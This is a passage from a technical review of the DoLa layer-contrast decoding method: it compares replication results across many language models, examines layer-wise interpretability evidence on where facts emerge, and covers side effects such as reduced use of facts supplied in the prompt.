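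Most of Qwen2-72B's 17-point drop in MC2, from 63 to 46, comes from choosing the setting by its MC1 score. The researchers chose α = 0.5 because it gave the highest MC1 score, 39.2. At α = 0.1, MC1 was only about a point lower, at 38.1, but MC2 was 59.7. The loss on MC1 is more certain, because every setting they tried scored at least five points below plain decoding.

With no cut-off, DoLa raised Pythia's MC2 score by 15 points, more than it raised LLaMA-7B's, but reduced Pythia's FACTOR accuracy to 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even the best setting lost three points on FACTOR. The two tests used different candidate ranges, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, if DoLa had given Pythia better access to its facts, accuracy on a second test of facts should not have fallen almost to chance. Pythia's MC1 score was also near chance before DoLa was applied.

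Three baselines in the main table differ from those in the paper's appendix. The appendix's baseline for Qwen2-7B is almost certainly a copying error, because its three scores match, to four decimal places, those listed elsewhere in the appendix for DoLa with the lower half of the layers. The baseline's MC1 score of 35.5 would turn DoLa's loss into a gain. For Llama-3-70B, the appendix baseline is one to three points higher than the main table's, and DoLa falls slightly below it instead of matching it. For Llama-2-70B, the appendix baseline is about two points lower, which makes DoLa's result mixed. The large models show no clear benefit from DoLa with either set of baselines.

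### High cut-offs do not restore plain decoding

A high α probably does not explain why DoLa matched plain decoding on so many models in multiple-choice tests. At α = 1 DoLa writes the same text as greedy decoding, but in these tests the evaluator supplies the words, and a high α changes their scores by penalising nearly every token that was not the model's first choice.

High values of the cut-off α moved scores away from those of plain decoding. Raising α from 0 to 0.9 lowered Mistral's MC1 score from 31.6 to 27.3 and its accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 76.2% to 67.0%, but raised its MC2 score from 48.2 to 53.3. Llama-3-70B's MC1 score fell from 35.4 to 22.0. OLMo's MC2 score rose by 11 points, while its MC1 score fell by one. For models with nearly flat readouts, these changes must come from the cut-off, since the contrast adds almost nothing.

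### A second rerun, with gains on most models

Sakai and colleagues ran DoLa as a baseline to compare with their own rules for choosing the contrast layer. They chose the candidate ranges using the original validation procedure, which uses MC3 for TruthfulQA. To save memory, they ran the two largest LLaMA models with weights rounded to 8 bits. The table again gives plain decoding first and DoLa second.

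| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 | 20.6 → 30.5 | 58.2 → 61.7 | 58.3 → 62.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 30.5 | 42.7 → 59.0 | 22.4 → 32.9 | 60.7 → 62.5 | 62.5 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 → 32.0 | 47.1 → 57.7 | 24.6 → 33.0 | 62.5 → 63.5 | 68.3 → 69.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.5 → 58.7 | 24.8 → 32.7 | 62.8 → 63.5 | 72.1 → 70.4 |
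| Gemma-7B | 31.5 → 36.8 | 47.5 → 57.7 | 24.6 → 31.1 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 60.5 → 63.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 25.6 → 29.9 | 75.9 → 75.9 | 60.6 → 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 26.3 → 30.6 | 75.6 → 75.9 | 63.9 → 67.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5 → 34.3 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 23.9 → 29.7 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 56.5 → 61.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 42.6 → 3.0 | 22.0 → 31.1 | 67.7 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 40.4 |
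| Phi-2 | 28.5 → 33.4 | 42.8 → 55.5 | 21.9 → 30.3 | 57.8 → 61.7 | 54.6 → 58.5 |

On TruthfulQA, these gains extend to models released well after LLaMA. But the MC2 scores with DoLa are suspiciously similar, as they were in the original LLaMA results. All except Gemma-2-2B's lie between 55.5 and 59.0, although the models range from under 3 billion to 65 billion parameters and their scores without DoLa range from 40.4 to 49.1.

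Gemma-2-2B's MC2 score of 3.0 is probably an error. DoLa ranked the best answer above every false one on 34.3% of the questions. With four or five false answers in a list, the true answers must get at least a sixth of the total weight on each of those questions, so MC2 should be about 6 or higher. Only MC2 exponentiates the scores, which can produce numbers too large for a program to store. That failure, or a misprint, would not affect MC1 or MC3.

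### Why the two studies disagree about Mistral

The following table sets the two groups' TruthfulQA results for Mistral side by side.

| Study | Scoring | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Plain decoding | 31.6 | 48.1 | 23.9 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | DoLa with softmax, α = 0 | 31.6 | 48.2 | 23.9 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | DoLa with softmax, α = 0.1 | 29.9 | 48.4 | 22.5 |
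| Da Silva and colleagues | DoLa without softmax | 33.5 | 62.8 | 31.8 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Final-layer logits plus 20, no early layer | 36.2 | 64.3 | 32.3 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Plain decoding | 30.8 | 48.0 | 25.6 |
| Sakai and colleagues | DoLa | 35.1 | 56.3 | 29.9 |

Without DoLa, the MC1 and MC2 scores from the two programs are within a point of each other, so a different prompt or model version is unlikely to be the cause. The MC3 scores without DoLa also differ, by 1.7 points, which suggests a small difference in how the programs compute MC3.

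The candidate range can't explain the conflicting results either. For DoLa on Mistral, Sakai and colleagues used the lower half of the layers, while Da Silva and colleagues used all of the early layers. But Da Silva and colleagues got identical scores from these two ranges at α = 0.1, and their other two ranges changed MC1 by only about a tenth of a point. Because the range had so little effect, it also hardly matters that one group selected it by MC3 and the other by MC1.

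Sakai and colleagues do not state their value of α, but their TruthfulQA runs probably had no effective cut-off, which is also the setting that worked best for Mistral in the other study. On LLaMA-33B, they found that the standard deviation of DoLa's scores among the true answers to each question averaged 31.3. With the original penalty of 1,000 points for each token that fails the cut-off, a single failing token in one of three true answers would have produced a standard deviation of about 470, and failing tokens should be common at α = 0.1.

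This leaves the softmax as the most likely cause. Sakai and colleagues give a formula that includes it, but they write that they followed DoLa's evaluation protocol, which omits it for this test. Their results look more like scores computed without a softmax. In the first study, removing the softmax raised all three of Mistral's scores, as in the second study. The cut-off in the first study raised MC2 but lowered the other two scores.

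Mistral's scores also barely depended on which layer DoLa subtracted. Sakai and colleagues tried four selection rules, and all gave an MC1 score of 35.0 or 35.1 and an MC2 score of 56.3 or 56.4, although one rule used the upper half of the network and the others the lower half. If the layers held different information about the answers, the scores should have differed more. Nearly flat readouts from these layers would explain why the scores were so similar. If the softmax was missing, they would also explain the gain, through the bonus for long answers.

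This explanation does not fully account for the scores. Mistral's MC2 score without the softmax was 62.8 in one study, and its score with DoLa was 56.3 in the other. The scores for LLaMA-7B differ similarly, with an MC2 of 56.5 in the second study that falls between the original paper's 52.2 with the softmax and 63.8 without it. The two groups' programs must differ in some other way. Running Mistral with and without the softmax in Sakai and colleagues' code would show how much of the gain comes from the scoring.

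The same doubt applies to their gains on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, where switching between the four rules changed TruthfulQA scores by at most half a point. It applies less to LLaMA-7B, where the choice of rule changed MC2 by up to seven points. In the first study, all seven smaller models scored between 59.7 and 64.7 on MC2 without the softmax. If Da Silva and colleagues had copied the original scoring, they would have reported that DoLa worked on all seven.

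### FACTOR gains depend on the passages

In both studies, DoLa made almost no difference to Mistral's score on FACTOR's news passages. The best DoLa result was 76.2% against 75.8% for plain decoding in one study, and both scored 75.9% in the other. Da Silva and colleagues tested only the news passages, but Sakai and colleagues also tested the Wikipedia passages, where DoLa raised Mistral's score by 4.0 points. They found similar gains there for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose news scores also hardly changed. These gains are unlikely to be chance, because the Wikipedia part has 2,994 questions, which gives a score near 60% a standard error of about 0.9 points.

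In the FACTOR results of both reruns and the original paper, DoLa never added more than 1.1 points where plain decoding already scored above 65%. Where plain decoding scored lower, DoLa raised every result except those of GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Gemma-2-2B. The 65% threshold only describes these data. The reason for it is unclear, since a model that scores 76% still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong and so has room to improve.

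DoLa works on Mistral for some passages but not others, which makes it harder to sort models into those it works on and those it doesn't. The Wikipedia gain may have little to do with contrasting layers. Mistral scored between 64.4% and 64.6% under all four selection rules, even though two used the upper half of the network and two used the lower half. The cut-off or the way scores are added up could produce the same gain by itself. On LLaMA-7B, by contrast, the choice of layers changed FACTOR accuracy by almost nine points.

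### MPT-7B and GPT-2 Medium

In the original paper, Chuang and colleagues tested two models from outside the LLaMA family and got opposite results. On MPT-7B, the method raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.3% on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages and from 67.4% to 68.5% on its news passages. StrategyQA accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.3%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 8.3% to 8.0%. The largest improvement was on TruthfulQA's free-form questions, where the share of truthful answers rose by 16 points.

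That last result is the best evidence that DoLa can help a model other than LLaMA. MPT-7B generated these answers itself, so the missing softmax did not contribute to the gain. However, the result depends on the discontinued GPT-3 judge.

DoLa also lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages from 31.6% to 20.9%, in addition to the drop to 22.2% on the news passages. On TruthfulQA, the model's MC3 score fell from 20.0 to 16.4, while MC1 and MC2 changed by about half a point.

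GPT-2 Medium's small size, which Chuang and colleagues blame for the drop in accuracy, does not explain how far it fell. If the contrast had only added noise, accuracy should have moved towards 25%, the score for guessing. The Wikipedia result is about five standard errors below that, so the contrast must have systematically favoured false continuations. Pythia, which has almost 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, also came close to chance on FACTOR without a cut-off.

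The word embedding may be part of the problem, because GPT-2, like MPT-7B, uses the same matrix for its input and output. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B but do not mention doing so for GPT-2. Repeating the GPT-2 test without layer 0 would take little compute and would show whether the model's size contributed to the failure.

Excluding layer 0 is not always enough. Sakai and colleagues did so for Gemma-2-2B, and DoLa still lowered its accuracy on news by 21 points. The cause may be a problem that Da Silva and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family, where early readouts gave one token a probability of nearly 1. The other tokens then have tiny early probabilities, and small differences between these decide the contrast. Suppose two words have final probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and early probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. The ratios of final to early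 probability are 40 million and 1 billion, so DoLa prefers the less likely word by a factor of 25. The usual cut-off does not prevent this, because both words pass it.

Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the explanation based on model size. Its chapter on DoLa presents the 2023 results again, without adding newer models or discussing the replication. The chapter still describes DoLa as an improvement that "could potentially be applied to any transformer-based LLMs".

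The 2023 paper reports that the repetition penalty improved DoLa's reasoning scores, while Chuang's thesis reports that DoLa gets worse as the penalty grows. Both can be true if a mild penalty helps and a strong one hurts.

### Size, architecture, training or tuning

Size does not predict where DoLa helps. In the second rerun, Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained almost four points on both halves of FACTOR, while Gemma-2-2B lost heavily. In the first rerun, none of the three models with at least 70 billion parameters clearly benefited. GPT-2 Medium may be too small for the method, but exceeding some minimum size evidently does not guarantee a gain.

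Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no feature that separated the successes from the failures. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, for example, have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same vector and vocabulary sizes, and the same type of attention. The only listed differences in design are Llama-2-7B's longer context window and the value of a tiny constant in the normalisation step. Yet with the softmax, DoLa raised MC2 by 11.5 points on LLaMA-7B and by only 0.5 on Llama-2-7B. The cause is therefore more likely to be how Meta trained the two models.

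The most visible difference in training is its length. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on one trillion tokens and Llama-2-7B on two trillion. Pythia, the only other model in that study with a clear TruthfulQA gain, had the shortest training, at 0.3 trillion tokens. MPT-7B had no clear gain, although it was trained on one trillion tokens, as LLaMA-7B was. No model in the study known to have been trained on two trillion tokens or more gained clearly. Da Silva and colleagues consider it possible that longer training changes how predictions form across the layers.

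There is some evidence against longer training as the cause of DoLa's failures. In OLMo, the probabilities of answer tokens already rose late in the network after only 0.1 trillion tokens of training, a pattern that the researchers associate with those failures. The models with short training are also among the oldest, so their data and training methods differ in many other ways. The researchers also considered a second training stage on higher-quality text, but this cannot be the general cause because, according to their list, neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 had one.

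OLMo's developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training, and running DoLa on them would test more directly whether training length matters. If it does, DoLa should improve an early checkpoint but not a late one. Amber is another candidate, since it has nearly the same design as LLaMA-7B and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Da Silva and colleagues included it in other experiments but not in their tests of DoLa.

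Better tuning might fix some of the failures, but probably few. The first rerun searched the candidate ranges only at α = 0.1, and did not try a single fixed layer or a weaker contrast. On Mistral, Llama 3 and OLMo, changing the range made little difference, so a finer search over layers would gain little. Tuning is more likely to help Qwen2, whose scores changed considerably with the range. But even with the best range at α = 0.1, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages was 67.8%, below the 69.3% it reached with plain decoding.

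## Measurements inside the network: do facts appear late?

DoLa assumes that the right answer gains probability in the later layers, that a plausible wrong answer is already readable in earlier ones, and that the early readout reflects what the model has computed by then. Layer-by-layer measurements test these assumptions more directly than benchmark scores do, because the length bonus and the cut-off can raise a score even when the early layer contributes nothing.

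DoLa's formula shows what such measurements would have to find. Suppose a true answer $t$ and a false answer $f$ both pass the cut-off, and let $R_\ell = q_\ell(t)/q_\ell(f)$ be the ratio of their probabilities at layer $\ell$. Plain decoding prefers the true answer when $R_N > 1$. DoLa prefers it when its contrast score is higher:

$$\log\frac{q_N(t)}{q_M(t)} > \log\frac{q_N(f)}{q_M(f)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R_N > R_M$$

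The true answer therefore only has to become more probable relative to the false one after the contrast layer $M$, even if the false one is still more probable at the final layer.

| Ratio at the contrast layer | Ratio at the final layer | Plain decoding picks | DoLa picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | false answer | true answer |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | false answer | false answer |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | true answer | false answer |

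The Washington State example has ratios of 0.1 and about 0.8, so DoLa corrects the error. If the two answers are equally likely at the contrast layer, DoLa makes the same choice as plain decoding. If the true answer loses part of its lead in the later layers, DoLa turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Names and dates settle late

The original evidence was the divergence map for LLaMA-7B's answer about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model's predictions for the name and date kept changing into the last few layers. The count on news text showed the same tendency in a larger sample, where the word embedding was the most divergent layer much less often for names than for other words.

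Chuang and colleagues caution that the count is noisy, because they fed LLaMA-7B existing text instead of letting it generate its own. The model may have predicted an ordinary word where the text had a name, or the reverse. Such mismatches would probably make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

A more serious limitation is that divergence measures how much a prediction changes, not whether it becomes more accurate. If LLaMA-7B had wrongly named the novelist Chinua Achebe, who never won the prize, the divergence could have been just as high. The map and the count show that the model settles on names in the late layers, but neither includes a comparison of true and false names.

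In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used a more reliable readout, the tuned lens, and confirmed that facts appear late. The tuned lens applies a separate linear transformation to each layer, trained so that the layer's readout matches the final prediction as closely as possible. The table gives the average layer at which the model's final predicted token first ranked top. Both models have 32 layers.

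| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| One-token factual answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

In long answers, the tokens after the first ranked top at much earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token ranked top at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Contrasting with an upper layer should therefore matter most at the start of a name.

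These averages include only correct answers. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to separate false facts from replies that stated no fact. The first token again took more layers than the later ones, but this time long answers did not take more layers than one-token answers. The researchers suggest that a model may need less effort to begin a false answer. If so, wrong answers would be readable earlier, as DoLa assumes. But the right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the comparison does not show how right and wrong answers to the same question differ across layers.

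### Right and wrong answers tend to rise together

Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of the correct answer, the incorrect answer and the highest-ranked token at every layer on TruthfulQA. The correct and incorrect answers both had a low probability for many layers, then began to rise at the same layer. The researchers conclude that contrasting with early layers is relatively uninformative. If two answers have the same small probability at the contrast layer, the ratio $R_M$ above is 1, and DoLa keeps the model's original choice.

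The plots are strong evidence against the idea that a wrong answer is prominent from the start. They are weaker evidence that the contrast contains no information, because DoLa uses ratios, and probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ both look like zero on such a plot even though one is a hundred times the other. Averaging over questions could also hide differences that matter for single answers. Plotting the logarithm of $R_\ell$ for each question would be a better test.

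Nor does the joint rise explain why DoLa helps some models and not others. Da Silva and colleagues do not describe a different pattern for LLaMA-7B or Pythia, the two models whose TruthfulQA scores clearly improved in their rerun. They looked for differences between models with a second measure, which they call apathy. It compares the residual stream $r$ with the output $h$ that an attention or feed-forward part adds to it:

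$$A(r,h) = \left(1 + \frac{r\cdot h}{\|r\|\,\|h\|}\right)\left(\|r\| - \|h\|\right)$$

If the stream has length 10 and the addition is at right angles to it, apathy is 8 for an addition of length 2 and 1 for an addition of length 9. High apathy means the layer hardly changes the stream. Apathy stayed low for more layers in some models than in others, and it seemed to start rising at about the same layer as the predicted token. However, doubling both $r$ and $h$ doubles apathy. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so apathy could rise even if each layer changed the stream by the same proportion.

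Gupta and colleagues found a similar joint rise when the prompt listed the possible answers. On MMLU, a test with four lettered options, all four letters moved to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network. The later layers then reordered them.

To check this without relying on the readout, they used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They copied states from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late layer.

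The middle layers showed some fixed preferences. Pythia favoured option A on MMLU, and on the sentiment test "positive" stayed ahead, on average, until the last layer. Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions could help correct such preferences, but they are biases towards particular answers rather than factual errors.

### The readout lags behind the computation

Da Silva and colleagues took their approach from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), in which Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues studied how models choose among lettered options. Wiegreffe's team gave a model the same question twice, reordering the options so that the right letter was A in the first run and B in the second. Then they copied the hidden state at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed from A to B.

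In a 32-layer OLMo model, the copied state first changed the answer decisively at layer 24. The largest increases in the readout came later, at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model takes a couple of layers to turn the encoded choice into a higher score for the letter. During those layers, the early readout does not show an answer that the hidden state already contains.

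DoLa would treat the late increase as new information, although the later layers mostly carry forward a choice made at layer 24. The contrast could still help if only true answers rose this way, but if the later layers promote whichever option the model has selected, they will also promote its mistakes. Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only correct predictions, so their experiment does not show which is the case. It also tested answers listed in the prompt, not facts recalled from memory.

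One of their results does resemble what DoLa describes. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo and a small Qwen model first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched to the correct letters only at layers 29 and 23, respectively. Since the correct answer replaced an expected but wrong one late, a contrast with a layer before the switch should favour the correct answer.

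In the lowest layers, the readout is unreliable in a different way. With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of Pythia's top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. The raw readout, which DoLa uses, ranked mostly rare tokens first and greatly underestimated common tokens.

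The tuned lens might favour common words because they dominate its training. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a version that reduced the influence of "the" by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the preference probably reflects what those layers contain.

An accurate readout of the lowest layers would therefore consist mostly of common words like "the" and "of", rather than a plausible wrong city. Subtracting it would favour rarer words, true or false. The raw readout of these layers misses even the common words, which adds to the evidence from the nearly flat readouts described earlier that it is inaccurate there. It is less inaccurate in the upper layers, where it gradually approaches the final prediction.

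### Right answers inside wrong predictions

DoLa can correct an error only if the network contains some trace of the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such traces in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from PopQA, which asks about facts such as a person's birthplace. They counted an answer as a failure if the first token of the right answer did not get the highest final score among tokens containing letters or digits.

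For each failure, they examined the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They counted the right answer as readable if its highest score in those layers was higher than that of any decoy. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. They used a small trained classifier as well as the raw readout and the tuned lens.

| Method of reading the middle layers | Failures with a readable right answer |
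|---|---|
| Raw readout | 23% to 42% |
| Tuned lens | 33% to 43% |
| Trained classifier | 27% to 31% |
| Same classifier, trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

Guessing among nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time, close to the result with random labels. The right answer could therefore be read out much more often than by chance, although all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

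A decoding rule could use these traces, but they may not help DoLa. The traces are in the middle layers, and DoLa may subtract one of those layers. If the right answer was closer to the winning answer in that layer than in the final layer, the contrast pushes the right answer further down. The test does not show how often this happens, because it compared the right answer with decoys instead of the wrong answer the model gave.

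Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state. Raising the right answer's support to its typical level when the model succeeds made its first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures. Lowering the wrong answer's support to its typical level in successes did so in only 3% to 8%. This suggests that most failures came mainly from too little support for the right answer rather than a strong wrong answer. "Seattle" in DoLa's opening example is a strong wrong answer, so the example may not represent most factual errors. The first edit requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used as a decoding method.

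They also found that the model's average final state favoured the wrong answer in 67% to 82% of failures, and that this bias was linked to token frequency. Removing the frequency-related part of the final state recovered the right token in only 2% to 5% of failures. If subtracting a low layer mainly removes an advantage for common words, it would probably help about as rarely.

Another experiment tested how late in the network support for a fact appears. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and one that did not. They copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failing one. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. Much of the difference between the successful and failing runs was therefore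 present before the last quarter of the network.

However, the last quarter of the layers may add more information about the fact. Copying only the outputs of its feed-forward networks from the successful run into the failed one corrected 50% to 90% of the failures. This is some of the best evidence for DoLa's idea that late layers contribute information about specific facts. But those networks had processed the successful run's hidden state, so their outputs may partly repeat information it already contained.

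Two other studies locate much of the processing of facts before the top layers. Ryu and colleagues measured a signal that was high when a model generated names, numbers and other factual tokens, and near zero for function words. The signal was strongest at layers 12 to 18 in their Llama and Qwen models, though more spread out in Qwen, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. False tokens produced abnormal spikes more often than other tokens, so a strong signal in these layers does not mean that the fact is right.

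In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended correct or incorrect one-word answers to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Across six models, simple classifiers were best at telling correct answers from incorrect ones between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, and their accuracy then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points towards the end. This is weaker evidence about recall, because the models were processing answers that Marín had supplied instead of producing their own.

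### When later layers add the error

Later layers sometimes make a prediction worse. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, all the examples had wrong labels. The researchers measured accuracy with the whole network and with the later layers switched off. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 datasets, in per cent.

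| Model | Wrong examples: whole network | Wrong examples: later layers off | Correct examples: whole network | Correct examples: later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain in these averages is clearly larger than chance. But when the examples were wrong, Llama-2-7B was more accurate at layer 19 than at the final layer on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply at a certain depth, around layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J.

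Researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers that copied labels from earlier examples. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 39%. It barely changed accuracy when the examples were correct.

This is the unfavourable case for DoLa, in which the true answer's ratio falls after the contrast layer. Halawi and colleagues did not test DoLa, and prompts full of wrong examples are unusual. With correct examples, accuracy generally rose with depth. Even then, on most of the datasets, stopping at the layer where the results for correct and wrong examples separated worked better than using the full network.

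## Side effects: supplied context, other languages and instructions

DoLa acts on every word a model writes, so it also affects tasks that don't depend on recalling facts. Researchers have measured worse performance when models answer from text in the prompt, work in languages other than English or follow formatting instructions. Some of these drops result from the contrast itself, while others appear only with certain models or ranges of candidate layers.

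### New facts in the prompt

If a prompt gives the name of a company's new chief executive, the model should use that name rather than the one it memorised in training. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods meant to bring out memorised facts make models ignore such information. They used MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, and supplied deliberately false facts with each question.

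One prompt includes the statements that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The question is what the official language is in the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife was a US citizen, so the correct answer under the supplied facts is German. A model that relies on its memory will answer English. Each prompt contains solved examples to show the model that it should use the supplied facts.

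The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with plain decoding and then with DoLa. The last row uses MeLLo, which splits the question into steps and has the model check its answer to each step against the supplied facts.

| Set-up | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 solved examples | 68.5 → 52.3 | 78.3 → 58.3 |
| 5 solved examples | 78.7 → 63.7 | 84.5 → 67.7 |
| 10 solved examples | 81.3 → 66.5 | 86.1 → 70.2 |
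| 10 solved examples, with written reasoning | 82.5 → 62.5 | 86.3 → 70.3 |
| MeLLo | 54.5 → 39.4 | 63.8 → 35.6 |

DoLa lost between 15 and 28 points in every set-up. The 7B model gained little factuality in return. Its MC1 score on TruthfulQA fell from 37.6 to 32.9, and the share of supported claims in its biographies fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the 13B model, the share of supported claims rose from 52.5% to 59.8%.

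Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in memorised knowledge. To check this, they collected 2,000 answers and found the first token in each that distinguished the new fact from the memorised one. If the two answers were "United States" and "United Kingdom", they ignored "United" and compared the words after it. DoLa lowered the average probability of the new fact's token and raised that of the memorised one. This confirms that the probabilities moved towards memory, but not why they did. The questions also came from a set chosen because models resist the new facts in it, so the shift may be smaller on ordinary prompts.

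DoLa's formula suggests a more specific cause. Both layers have processed the same prompt, so the early layer's prediction may already include much of the prompt's influence, which the subtraction then removes. Chuang and colleagues had observed that words copied from the question were largely settled by the middle layers. Suppose the final layer gives "German" a probability of 0.80 and "English" 0.15, while the early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The ratio of final to early probability is 2 for "German" and 3 for "English", so DoLa answers "English" even though both layers strongly preferred "German".

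This side effect follows from how the method works, but it depends on how much information from the prompt has reached the contrast layer. If that layer's next-token distribution is nearly flat, the answer copied from the prompt remains the top-ranked one.

Random sampling probably made the losses in this experiment larger. Bi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves the model's probabilities almost unchanged. If the contrast layer in the example gave "English" 0.10 instead of 0.05, greedy decoding with DoLa would still choose "German". But if these were the only two candidates, DoLa would give "English" a probability of 0.43, compared with about 0.16 under plain decoding. Longer answers give more chances to sample a wrong token, which may be why written reasoning helped plain decoding slightly but hurt DoLa on the 7B model. Repeating the experiment with greedy decoding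 would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of DoLa.

Methods that don't contrast layers can also weaken a model's use of the prompt. With three solved examples in the prompt, inference-time intervention, which shifts activations, reduced the 7B model's accuracy to 51.9%, about as much as DoLa did. TruthX, which also edits activations, reduced it to 26.7%.

### Original and altered passages

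Comparing accuracy on Natural Questions and NQ-Swap helps distinguish greater reliance on memory from a general decline in performance. Natural Questions contains real search queries, which can be given to a model with a passage containing the answer. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in the passage with another name, so the model must follow the passage even where it contradicts what the model learned. A method that only strengthened memorised facts should lose accuracy on the altered passages but not on the original ones.

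Three studies ran DoLa on both kinds of passage. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) covers Llama-2-7B-chat. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tested two Llama 3 models, and Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, tested Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives accuracy for plain decoding, then for DoLa. The DoLa figures for Llama 3 and Qwen are for the upper half of the layers.

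| Model | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32.5 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.7 → 69.5 | 60.6 → 61.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 71.1 → 70.4 | 76.1 → 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.3 → 39.0 | 44.9 → 32.5 |

Only Llama-2-7B-chat shows the pattern expected from reliance on memory, and its loss of five points is much smaller than the losses on MQuAKE. The Llama 3 models hardly changed, which fits the nearly flat early readouts that Sun measured in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When contrasting used the lower half of the layers, their scores on both kinds of passage stayed within 0.2 points of plain decoding.

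Qwen2.5-14B lost nine points even when the passage agreed with the facts, so most of its loss must come from something other than conflict between the two. A judge model also rated fewer answers as truthful (81.3% instead of 89.8% on the original passages), so correct answers that exact matching missed because of their wording can't explain the whole drop. The range of candidate layers is a likely cause. Da Silva and colleagues had found that the upper half of the layers was much worse than the lower half for Qwen2-7B on FACTOR. Subbalakshmi and colleagues used only the upper half, so their results don't show whether a lower range would avoid the loss.

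They also found that DoLa made Qwen2.5 models refuse far more often on TruthfulQA. The share of "I have no comment" replies rose from 6.0% to 30.5% on the 7B model, from 22.5% to 54.5% on the 14B model and from 18.8% to 43.5% on the 32B model. DoLa had the opposite effect on the original LLaMA models, so contrasting layers does not always discourage copying that phrase from the prompt.

Summaries of supplied text changed less. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of dialogue summaries that a judge model rated as truthful fell from 73.0% to 69.0%. For news summaries, the share fell by half a percentage point, and the score for supported claims rose from 0.889 to 0.908.

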